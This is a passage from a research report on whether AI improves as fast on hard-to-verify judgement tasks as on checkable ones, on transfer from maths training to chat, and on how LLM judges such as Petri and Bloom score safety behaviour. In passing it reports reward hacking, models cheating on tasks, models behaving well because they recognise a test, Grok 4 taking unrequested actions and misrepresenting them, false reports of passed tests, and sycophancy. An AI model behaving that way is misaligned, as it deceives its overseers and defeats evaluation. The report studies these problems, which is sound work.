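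METR's other tests in 2026 point to a similar gap. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on a contest to train a small language model quickly, where results are easy to score.

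METR has only a few judgement tasks, and Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The November results are good evidence that models are still weaker at these tasks than at software, but poor evidence that models are improving at them more slowly.

### The same code, scored by tests and by people

Software and philosophy tasks differ in almost every way, so a cleaner comparison scores the same piece of work twice, once with a program and once with a person. METR did this in August 2025, using work by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, by then an older model.

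METR's *Research Update* describes 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' developers 20 minutes to four hours each. The model passed the developers' tests on an average of 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points. It never saw those tests, and METR excluded attempts in which it had found the original solution online. METR staff then read 15 of the submissions and judged that all of them needed substantial further work before a project could accept them.

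The table shows the share of the 15 submissions with each kind of fault.

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 submissions) | Passed the tests (4 submissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or similar errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

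Code that passed the tests was much more likely to work but was little better in other ways. We would expect this pattern if training had improved only what tests can measure. But METR did not compare the model with an earlier version, so the other faults could equally have been declining along with the bugs. METR saw the model make decent but incomplete progress on documentation and code quality, and suggests that these skills might be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

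The faults were also fairly quick to fix. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work had taken. These are rough guesses by people who didn't maintain the projects. Both projects have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic set-up that didn't show the model's full ability.

METR's review of patches with project maintainers found that by 2026, maintainers would accept about half of the AI patches that passed automated tests. None were acceptable in the 2025 study, but only four submissions had passed the tests. If half of such submissions were acceptable even then, the chance of finding none in a sample of four would be 1 in 16. The two studies also used different projects and reviewers, so the apparent rapid improvement in qualities that tests miss is plausible but poorly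 measured.

### Judging research proposals

A good research proposal is even harder to verify than good documentation, because its value may not be clear for years. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from Anthropic and its Fellows Program, tested whether models can tell which of two AI safety research proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would do so in 77%.

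Baig and colleagues put much of their effort into finding preferences that other experts would share. For each research question, four researchers first scored the proposals separately. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements within each pair and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared preferences only between the pairs, so two people who had persuaded each other could not raise the agreement figure.

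Before discussion, agreement between the pairs was 53%. It rose to 68% for preferences that researchers held with "strong" confidence after discussion. Some of the original disagreements were about substance, such as whether a technique would work. Others came from misreading a proposal, which a conversation can quickly correct. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and allowed comparisons between proposals for different questions. This brought estimated agreement to 77%.

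Filtering changes which expert judgements count but, unlike discussion, can't improve them. The benchmark includes 92 pairs where at least some experts saw a clear difference, and leaves out the closer choices that take up much of a research manager's time. The 92 pairs should be among the easier comparisons, so a low score is more worrying than it would be on a random sample of proposals.

The 77% figure is an approximation. Baig and colleagues drew one researcher's score at random for each proposal, so the two scores in a comparison could come from people with different standards. Agreement was 83% when they used only researchers who had scored both proposals, but only 50 of the 92 pairs had such researchers.

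A sample of 92 also leaves a lot of room for chance. The standard error of Fable 5's score is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92), or about 5 points, which gives a 95% interval from 50% to 70%. The bottom of that range is what guessing would achieve. Treating the human figure as a separate sample of 92 pairs puts the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers at 17 points, give or take 13. The gap is therefore probably real, but it could be as small as 4 points or as large as 30. (The true margin may differ somewhat, because the two figures use the same pairs and one proposal can appear in up to ten of them.)

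The benchmark is much too small to measure a trend. Reliably detecting an improvement from 60% to 65% would take roughly 1,500 pairs for each model. Almost every model tested scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which are among the strongest on general tests of AI agents. These scores are consistent with either no progress on this kind of judgement or progress of several points a year.

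Some of Fable 5's weakness may be specific to pairs in which both proposals answer the same question. It scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the remaining 18 right, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. A consistent error like this might be easier to correct than a general lack of judgement.

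### Better studies, but not better questions

In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) compared several generations of models on political science research. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of American politics. Each model had 15 attempts, and together they produced more than 260 usable proposals. Doctoral students and LLM judges compared these with condensed versions of highly cited papers by the political economist James Snyder, without knowing which was which. They judged which study would answer its own question more convincingly and, separately, which would teach them more about something important.

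On the first question, the graders preferred GPT-4's design to Snyder's only 9% of the time. Models improved little for nearly two years, but then almost all the leading models released from January 2026 onwards beat Snyder's published designs. Earlier models tended to propose crude comparisons, such as between states that had adopted a policy and states that hadn't. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, where some outside event affects otherwise similar places differently.

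No program can decide whether a study design is convincing, so this is a large improvement on a task without a verifier. The contest was not quite fair to Snyder, whose studies had to use existing data and were in some cases decades old. Nobody had to carry out the models' proposals, and the models had seen summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers. These advantages may explain why the models won, but not why the 2026 models did so much better than earlier ones, which had the same advantages.

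Most models still lost on the importance of the question, but the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were more important. Hall and Myers leave open whether models lack a sense of what matters in political science or whether the field has no shared standard for them to meet. If experts don't agree, a model has nothing definite to learn, and any improvement would be hard to detect with a benchmark.

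This fits the earlier comparison of the bug fix and the message, where the main differences were agreement and noise. The doctoral students had no answer key for research design, but their field has fairly settled ideas about what makes causal evidence convincing. AI seems able to improve quickly at a task like that. It may improve more slowly where experts disagree, whether or not a program could do the grading.

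Hall and Myers also cite an October 2026 analysis by P-Zero of "experimental research taste" in AI research. By P-Zero's measure, AI now chooses its own experiments better than human experts do, and its score has doubled about every three months since the end of 2025. If so, at least one kind of judgement is improving about as fast as software skill. The contrast with TASTE may arise because many AI experiments give a clear result within days, while the value of a safety proposal can depend on systems that don't exist yet.

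### A null result on METR's own tasks

If checkability drives progress, models might also do better on the more checkable tasks within software. In June 2026 a researcher with access to METR's task data looked for this pattern and found almost no sign of it.

The researcher had GPT-5.4 enter each task's environment and rate the task on about 25 features. These included whether an agent could easily check its own score, whether it would get useful error messages, whether the task resembled common training material, and whether it required new ideas. The researcher then compared these ratings with how far the success rates of four models from Anthropic and OpenAI were above or below expectations. If a model's time-horizon curve predicted a 60% success rate based on a task's length and the model achieved 80%, the task counted as 20 points easier than expected.

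Before running the full analysis, the researcher named three task features or combinations of features as the most promising. One was that an agent can easily estimate its score and needs no new ideas. Another was that an agent can solve the task by improving its answer step by step with known methods, or that the task is simple enough not to need this. The effects were small, the margins of error were wide, and one of the three effects was the opposite of what the researcher expected. In the wider set of features, only whether known approaches were enough to solve the task had a detectable link with success, and that link was barely detectable and appeared on only one of three measures.

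The result counts against the idea that, among software tasks, the more checkable ones are reliably easier for AI. It is much weaker evidence against verifier's law. METR can grade all these tasks automatically, so the study had no uncheckable tasks for comparison. The ratings also mostly measured whether an agent could check its work during an attempt, whereas verifier's law is about whether a developer can score attempts during training.

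The data had other problems that could hide a real link. A person did only limited checking of GPT-5.4's ratings, and some features were vague. METR scores any attempt in which a model cheats as zero, even if the model could have solved the task honestly. The researcher still believes that AI is much stronger at some kinds of task than others, and thinks the most likely explanations are how close a task is to the training data and whether a model can improve its answer in small steps.

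### Performance on work that employees assign

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees give them than on the tasks in METR's original set, which are easier to verify.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the difference using data from OpenAI and Google. Naam, an author and investor, compared estimates of the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal figures as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google, so the extrapolated estimates would be roughly nine hours and six hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

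This is one of the few direct comparisons of rates, and it supports the view that benchmarks overstate progress elsewhere. But the tasks employees assign differ from METR's in ways besides how easy they are to check. They may have vaguer instructions, depend on knowledge that only colleagues have, or involve tools the model handles badly. Employees may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would hold down the measured horizon even if ability were growing fast.

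### Why the rates are hard to compare

The choice of benchmarks skews these comparisons, as it skews Wei's evidence for verifier's law. Developers tend to favour work that is easy to check and problems that they expect models to solve soon. In an informal note on the limits of time horizons, a researcher at METR (2026) says that METR, like most benchmark developers, mostly makes tasks that current models can't do but may manage within one or two years. A benchmark made this way is likely to show rapid improvement.

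The scales also differ. A time horizon has no upper limit, so it can keep doubling. On TASTE, guessing scores 50% and another researcher would score about 77%, so a model can gain only 27 points before it matches the human estimate. A model's scores on that test could not follow an exponential curve even if it improved as fast at judging proposals as at programming. The ratings for evaluation design are coarser still. A fair comparison could score software and judgement in the same units, such as how often experts prefer the model's work to a fixed set of human work. The political science study did this for its two questions, but human graders agreed too little on one of them for the comparison to support a strong conclusion.

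AI companies also put more effort into tasks they can check. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, which it noted companies had explicitly targeted. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models on unusual machine-learning problems without external tools, a set-up that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. WeirdML is scored automatically, so this result suggests that being checkable isn't enough to speed up progress on a task unless developers also train for it. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data for this test and could have missed a change.

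Checkability helps explain which tasks companies spend money on, since they prefer tasks on which training works. This makes the effect of checkability hard to separate from the effect of spending. If companies preferred checkable tasks only for convenience, spending the same amount on expert judgements might produce similar gains, but the gap in progress would remain if expert judgements are a worse training signal.

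AI may instead have improved faster on many checkable tasks because they resemble its training data. The internet contains a vast amount of code, often with tests and discussions of errors, but very few records of how managers decided to break bad news and how it went. The two explanations are hard to separate. For example, AI agents do better on MirrorCode, a set of coding tasks with precise specifications, than on METR's older tasks, but this could be because the specifications are easy to check or because companies already train on similar problems.

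Some tasks remain hard for AI even though success is easy to check. Time horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. Making coffee in the real world is also easy to check, but in the note on time horizons, a researcher estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for it at only about two minutes.

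The strongest experiment would separate these causes by holding the tasks fixed. METR's comparison of automated tests with human review comes closest, because it scores the same code both ways, and any training data that helped with one score was available for the other. Repeating the comparison on a series of models, with a few hundred submissions from each and the same reviewers, would show whether the number of patches that people accept grows as fast as the number that pass the tests.

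## Whether skill learned on checkable tasks carries over to judgement and tone

The difficulty of measuring subjective skills would matter less if training on maths and programming also made a model better at breaking bad news. Transfer is how much a model improves on a subjective task it never trained on, per unit of training on checkable tasks. It is useful to compare this with the improvement from training on the subjective task directly. If 5,000 maths problems raise a writing score by 10 points and 5,000 writing prompts raise it by 20, maths practice is half as effective as writing practice.

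Skill could carry over in three ways:

- **Reasoning.** Maths may teach habits, such as planning and breaking a problem into parts, that also help with a difficult message.
- **Self-checking.** A policy that learns to catch its own mistakes could improve a draft before sending it.
- **Judging.** A model that is good at maths may be a better LLM judge, and so supply better rewards for subjective work.

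### Chat quality after training on maths

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately while keeping the algorithm and the number of prompts the same. They started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model not yet trained to answer users. The last column of the table shows length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which an LLM judge compares the model's answers to everyday requests with a reference model's.

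| Training on 5,000 prompts | Maths (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Maths, program checks the answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Maths, reward model scores the answer | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects, small model checks the answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Chat, reward model scores the answer | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Maths training raised the chat score by 25.6 points, or 45% of the 56.9 points that chat training added. Chat training raised the maths score by 7.6 points without any answer key, nearly as much as the 8.2 points from maths training. Changing only the reward on the maths prompts made little difference to chat, since a reward model can favour good writing only if the prompts allow for it.

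The chat scores came from two LLM judges, not from people. The second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores (8.9 after maths training and 21.9 after chat training) but ranked the models in the same order. The reward model and both judges are language models, so some of the advantage of chat training may come from preferences they share.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found no transfer from maths to chat. Their Llama-3.1-8B had already learned to plan and answer by imitating about 6,000 responses from Google's Gemini. Training it on maths then raised its MATH-500 score from 18.8 to 24.7 but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 29.7 to 28.5. Training on chat raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 52.3.

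The starting point probably explains much of the difference. A raw model often fails to give a usable answer, and almost any reward for complete, relevant answers could fix that. Bhaskar and colleagues' comparisons fit this explanation. Raw Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.5 on AlpacaEval 2, while SimpleRL-Zoo, a version another team trained on maths, scored 35.4. Maths training seems to add little to a model that can already hold a conversation.

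Creative writing is a partial exception. The maths-trained SimpleRL-Zoo model scored 53.2 out of 100 for story chapters, compared with at most 39.1 for the raw model. Chat training from the same raw model gave 50.7, or 54.0 when the model planned before answering. GPT-4.1 judged the stories, and the two teams' training runs differed in other ways. Bhaskar and colleagues ran a blind human ranking on 50 prompts, but it included no maths-trained model, so neither study shows what people think of the writing of a model trained only on maths.

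### Rewards compared with imitation

Many reasoning models learned maths by imitating a stronger model's worked solutions, so their weaknesses elsewhere may have little to do with checkable rewards. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same maths problems, using either rewards for correct answers or imitation. On four tests that need little reasoning, average accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with rewards but fell to 21.1% or 29.0% with imitation, depending on whether the stronger model had reasoned at length.

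Huan and colleagues summarise such results with a Transferability Index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain on maths)

The model trained with rewards had an index of +29.3 on the four tests. Most of this comes from one test, a set of questions about a passage, where accuracy rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without that test, the index would be about 5. The index also divides by the gain in maths instead of the amount of training, so a model that learns little maths can get a very large value. One of the imitation-trained models scored +741.5 on other kinds of reasoning for this reason.

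The four tests cover reading, common sense about time, following simple instructions and spotting made-up facts, all scored for accuracy. The results show that rewarding maths doesn't necessarily damage a model's general abilities, but the tests don't measure tone.

### Losses in obedience, candour and variety

Rewarding only the final answer can weaken behaviour that the reward leaves out. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) added instructions such as "use no commas" to 420 maths problems and used a program to check whether models obeyed them. Maths training with rewards raised Qwen2.5-7B's average maths score from 13.6 to 28.4, but the share of responses that obeyed every instruction fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. The same share fell by less than two percentage points in each of three other small models, which could be chance.

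Long reasoning seems to be part of the cause. When Fu and colleagues let a 1.5-billion-parameter model write up to 8,000 tokens during training, it followed instructions 14.3% of the time, compared with 19.1% under a limit of 1,000. The much larger Qwen3-32B could evidently follow more instructions than it normally did, since repeating the instruction at the end of its reasoning raised this rate from 43.8% to 59.3%, though correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

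The damage can also vary by chance between training runs. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained Qwen2.5-7B five times to put maths answers in a box, then asked for a different format. Before training, 95% of responses contained the answer in the requested format. In four runs this share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points, and in the fifth it rose by 2.5.

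A program can check all these instructions, so the losses come from an incomplete reward, not subjectivity. Developers can often repair such a reward. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) examines whether models admit that a question has no answer. Ordinary maths training discourages this, because a guess sometimes earns a point and "I don't know" never does. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer at most 1% of unanswerable questions.

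Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded "I don't know" on those. The two models now declined 73% to 81% of unanswerable maths problems. They also declined 94% and 70% of unanswerable factual questions, which the training had not included, so training on a checkable maths task had made them more willing to admit ignorance outside maths. But a 1.5-billion-parameter model hardly improved on the maths problems, and Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on one set of competition problems fell from 55% to 47%.

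Maths training can also undo earlier gains in chat. When Yin and colleagues trained their chat-trained model on maths, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on checkable tasks also makes a model's reasoning less varied in wording, logic and meaning. This finding is about reasoning, so it doesn't establish that the model's stories or messages would become more uniform too.

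### Solving problems does not teach checking

If training a model on maths made it a better judge, that training could improve the rewards for subjective work. The evidence is discouraging even for judging maths. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to solve 19,200 maths problems and another to find errors in written proofs, using the same algorithm and number of updates for both.

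The table gives the share of proofs in which each model labelled every step correctly. It also gives balanced accuracy on proofs for olympiad problems, which is the average of a model's accuracy on correct proofs and its accuracy on flawed ones. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. In the earlier notation for grading errors, 1 − a − b equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so the last column shows roughly how much signal each model would provide as a grader.

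| Model | Every step labelled correctly | Balanced accuracy, olympiad proofs | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 48.2% | 53.8% | 0.08 |
| Trained to solve problems | 48.3% | 52.4% | 0.05 |
| Trained to check proofs | 74.7% | 66.4% | 0.33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no added training | 78.3% | 85.4% | 0.71 |

Training a small model briefly to solve problems did not make it better at checking proofs. A larger model or longer training might give a different result, but this one is consistent with METR's finding that models strong at software still judged philosophical arguments worse than people did.

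Self-checking shows a similar pattern. In *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025), a model that had learned by imitation marked only 4% of its own work as wrong, although 29% was actually wrong. Rewarding correct answers modestly improved its ability to detect errors. Adding a reward for accurate self-criticism helped much more, and the model then marked 21% of its work as wrong.

Skill at giving advice may carry over better than skill at judging answers. *Learning to Coach for Experiential Learning* (2026) describes a model that reads a first attempt at a problem and writes guidance for a second. In experiments with Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, training this model on maths rewards made its guidance more useful for text-based games and for following instructions. Both tasks are scored automatically, so it is unknown whether the guidance would also help with tact.

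### Graders for written proofs

Written proofs are harder to check automatically than a bug fix, but easier than a message to a colleague. A program can compare a final answer with a key, but faulty reasoning can lead to a correct answer, and many proofs have no final answer. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) applied automatic checks to the reasoning in 46,836 school-maths solutions with correct answers. About a third failed, though some of those rejections were mistaken. Training only on solutions that passed raised accuracy on a harder set of problems from 45.5% to 51.2%, compared with about 47% after training on solutions selected by their answers alone.

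Long explanations of medical or legal conclusions pose the same problem, but researchers have studied it most in proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. They built a better grader in four steps.

1. Mathematicians scored sample proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. The grader's reward was 1 minus the distance between its score and theirs.
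2. A grader could still earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score for invented reasons. Mathematicians therefore also scored the grader's criticisms, and DeepSeek trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to do the same. Adding its verdict to the reward raised the average quality of the criticisms from 0.85 to 0.96 by the meta-verifier's own measure.
3. The grader then supplied rewards for a policy that wrote proofs. Roughly a quarter of the reward depended on how accurately the policy criticised its own proof, because it had tended to declare its work correct.
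4. As the proofs became harder to judge, the grader read each one many times and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. In the last two rounds, these automatic labels fully replaced human ones.

The finished system had trained heavily against a learned grader, and its proofs still satisfied independent experts. Mathematicians gave its best proofs for the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, 118 points out of 120. The highest human score was 90.

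Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used no human labels. They had Claude models write each step of a proof both in words and in the formal language of the proof checker Lean. Another model tried to remove failures of syntax, and Lean's result for each formal step then became the label for the worded one. Many of the labels are doubtful. Claude Opus 5 reviewed 60 steps labelled as errors, from the two most common types of mathematical error, and judged 26 of them sound. The grader trained on these labels still beat one trained on human labels on four of five tests.

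Other teams adjust how they use a grader. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if all eight readings find it correct. If each reading independently misses a given flaw half the time, all eight miss it only 0.4% of the time. But if each reading also wrongly rejects a sound proof 5% of the time, a third of sound proofs fail. Readings by the same model also tend to miss the same flaws, so the real protection is weaker. *QED-Nano* (2026) chose a grader that needs little compute by comparing the advantages it would produce in training with those from a stronger model, which tests the grader on what the policy learns from.

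These methods depend on faults being easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out, as gaps in proofs and security flaws usually are. A meta-verifier can therefore catch a grader that invents faults in a proof. Faults in tone are not so easy to confirm, because a grader can call the message to the colleague cold and a second reader can disagree without either being mistaken.

### A constant penalty or a widening gap

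People disagree about whether there is a "generalisation barrier" between tasks that are easy to verify and those that are hard to verify. In a comment on the discussion forum LessWrong, Jacob Pfau guessed that training on a nearby checkable task most likely takes 3 to 10 times as many examples as training on the subjective task itself. Pfau's example was practising olympiad problems to get better at judging which of two proofs is clearer, and he noted that the factor isn't constant because of diminishing returns. If this is right, developers can make up for missing subjective rewards with more maths and code.

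Others in the same debate expect that if an LLM's judgement supplies the reward, how good the output looks and how good it is will diverge as training pressure grows. Optimists reply that someone who writes poor fiction can often recognise good fiction, and so can improve by practising alone. This works only while the writer's judgement stays sound on the new kinds of writing they produce through practice.

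A constant penalty implies that more training on checkable tasks keeps raising subjective quality, but slowly. A widening gap implies that the training grader's score keeps rising after an independent score has stalled or fallen. Both could happen, since the penalty applies to policies trained without a subjective grader and the gap to policies trained with one.

Yin and colleagues' smaller comparison fits Pfau's range. Their model scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval 2 with 1,000 chat prompts and 35.1 with 5,000 checkable questions from many subjects, a penalty of roughly five checkable questions per chat prompt. But with 3,000 chat prompts it scored 46.4, while General-Reasoner, which another team trained from the same raw model on about 230,000 checkable questions, scored only 30.3 with more than 75 times as many prompts. This looks more like a limit on how far checkable questions can raise chat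 scores than a constant penalty, although the other team used a different recipe and general chat is less close to maths than Pfau's example.

In experiments at OpenAI and Scale AI, quality fell while the proxy reward rose, which fits the prediction of a widening gap. Better reasoning may widen the gap faster. Bhaskar and colleagues gave a bonus to any answer containing the word "absolutely". By step 70, the word appeared in 96% of answers from a model that planned before answering and in 19% from one that didn't, though the second model caught up by step 100. With the ordinary reward model, planning also led to a larger increase in answers containing self-praise. The main counterexample is DeepSeek's work on proofs, where the grader kept improving alongside the policy.

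Yin and colleagues' figures suggest that a small amount of direct training on chat improves it more than a large amount of training on maths. But direct training needs a subjective grader, which the policy may learn to exploit.

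## How automated graders score safety behaviour, and how often they are right

Developers use LLM judges to evaluate finished models as well as to train new ones. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used one such tool, Petri, to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Petri tests for behaviour such as deception, sycophancy and cooperation with harmful requests. In May 2026 Anthropic transferred Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit.

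### One transcript through Petri

Petri uses an auditor model to stage a conversation with the model under test, called the target, and a judge model to score the transcript. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation, lists more than 170 built-in scenarios, including one that tests whether the target encourages a user who is having a manic episode. The auditor starts from a single paragraph of instructions, invents the user, writes the target's background instructions and plays the user for up to 30 turns. If the target pushes back, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else.

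Suppose the invented user has hardly slept for four days, feels wonderful and plans to resign tomorrow to start a company. The target praises his courage and drafts the resignation letter. The judge then reads the whole transcript, including any branches the auditor abandoned, and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 criteria, one of which is unprompted sycophancy. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains that the judge also writes a short justification for each score above 1, citing specific messages. If the judge gives an 8 for sycophancy and cites the praise, a researcher can read that message and decide whether the score is reasonable.

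The criteria can be very brief. *Customize judge*, a tutorial for an earlier version of Petri, gives "Rate deceptive behavior across the interaction" as its sample criterion for deception, which leaves the judge to work out what counts as deceptive.

Some of the built-in criteria assess the audit instead of the target. They cover whether the scenario was coherent and realistic, whether the conversation kept repeating itself, and whether the target recognised that it was being tested. Meridian Labs recommends checking these first, since a low sycophancy score means little if the conversation broke down.

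In Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), two auditors each ran 181 scenarios with every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Three judges, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, scored every transcript. Each published average therefore combines 1,086 scores, but these carry less information than 1,086 separate tests because they come from only 181 scenarios.

The averages also depend on how many scenarios give a model a chance to misbehave in a particular way, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary. A score of 0.1 for deception, on the published scale from 0 to 1, doesn't mean the model deceives people 10% of the time. Anthropic and Meridian Labs say comparisons between models are more meaningful than absolute scores. Such comparisons are sound if the judge makes the same mistakes about every model, but not if it scores some models more leniently because of their style. *Petri 2.0* reports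 no comparison between its judges and human labels.

### Bloom's rates and their validation

Anthropic's other tool, Bloom, measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. A version of it now runs on Petri's framework. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models for "delusional sycophancy", such as encouraging a user who believes they can communicate telepathically with their pet. One model turned a definition of the behaviour into scenarios, held five-turn conversations with each target, and scored each conversation from 1 to 10. Each target went through three sets of 100 conversations, and the published rate is the share of conversations that scored at least 7.

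Counting only transcripts that score 7 or higher makes the rate sensitive to small shifts in scoring. Suppose 12 of 100 transcripts score exactly 7 and another 18 score higher, for a rate of 30%. If a second judge ranked the transcripts the same way but scored each one a point lower, the rate would be 18%.

To validate the scores, Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their labels with the scores of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1, the judge they used for the published rates, came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. Spearman correlation measures how similarly two graders rank the same items. With only 40 transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.74 to 0.93.

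A rank correlation can't detect the one-point shift in the example, but Gupta and colleagues also compared the scores in bands. They found that Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently at the low and high ends. However, the 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, and three or four transcripts per behaviour are far too few to show whether the judge is better at recognising sycophancy than blackmail. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes by Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which probably helped those two judges come first and second.

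In a further test, the researchers instructed models to adopt ten odd habits, such as flattery or growing steadily more energetic, and hid these instructions from the judge. Bloom found clearly higher rates of nine of the habits in these models than in the ordinary model. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often. Bloom can therefore detect large differences in behaviour.

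The rate depends on the target and the judge, but also on which model conducts the conversations and how much reasoning Bloom's own model does. Models with and without the energetic habit differed by about 6 points on the 10-point scale when Opus 4.1 conducted the conversations, but by 1 point when GPT-5 did. In a test of whether four Claude models favour their own work, their ranking changed considerably with the amount of reasoning Bloom's model did, although Sonnet 4.5 nearly always had the lowest rate.

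Small differences in wording can also change whether a model replies safely. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) sent five models 370 harmful requests, each in five versions with the same meaning. For 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, the original wording got a safe reply and at least one other version got an unsafe one.

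An accurate score can also mislead if the target model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Petri 2.0 used more realistic scenarios, which lowered the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic expects the changes also reduced unspoken awareness, but has no firm evidence of how much.

### From acts to motives

The table orders five safety behaviours by what a grader has to decide, from visible acts to motives.

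| Behaviour | What the grader must decide | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file | Did it happen? | The record of commands |
| Refusing a request | Did the model decline, and did it then help anyway? | The full reply |
| Giving harmful advice | Could this hurt the person, and is anything missing? | Expert knowledge and facts about the person |
| Sycophancy | Did the model agree because the user wanted it to? | Its answer to a user with the opposite view |
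| Deception | Did the model know that its statement was false? | The information it had, and perhaps its reasoning |

Even refusal, a fairly visible act, is hard to detect by matching phrases. Zhou and colleagues tried a program that searched replies for fixed phrases, and it labelled fewer than 1% of replies unsafe. It missed most of the unsafe replies and most of the softer refusals. Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, found that a common kind of unsafe reply opened with a refusal and then provided the help anyway. A grader has to understand the whole reply to classify it correctly, so researchers use an LLM judge even for refusals.

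Grading deception involves several questions, including whether a model's report matches what it did. If a coding agent says it ran the tests and they all passed, a judge can catch a false report by checking the transcript to see whether the agent ran them. Anthropic found a similar pattern in Grok 4, which took actions nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when the auditor asked.

If the agent instead says it has fixed the bug, a judge that only reads the transcript may be unable to tell whether this is true. Gupta and colleagues recommend Bloom for subjective behaviours such as sycophancy and deception, and say it is less suitable for checking whether code works or whether a model completed a task. But judging deception often requires checking whether a statement is correct and, if it is false, whether it was a lie or a mistake.

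### Six judges and 356 replies

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, researchers from Canada's National Research Council and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority tested how consistent judges are across criteria and types of harm. They had GPT-4o-mini reply to 356 requests in English. Of these, 300 asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics.

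Six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, marked every reply yes or no on each of six criteria. The table shows their agreement with each other in English, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, with raw agreement in brackets.

| Criterion | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence, self-harm and crime |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model refuse? | 0.40 (99.8%) | 0.90 (95.5%) |
| Is the reply helpful? | 0.19 (90.1%) | 0.78 (90.2%) |
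| Is the reply safe? | −0.04 (73.8%) | 0.60 (92.0%) |
| Does it give warnings? | 0.13 (82.2%) | 0.52 (80.6%) |
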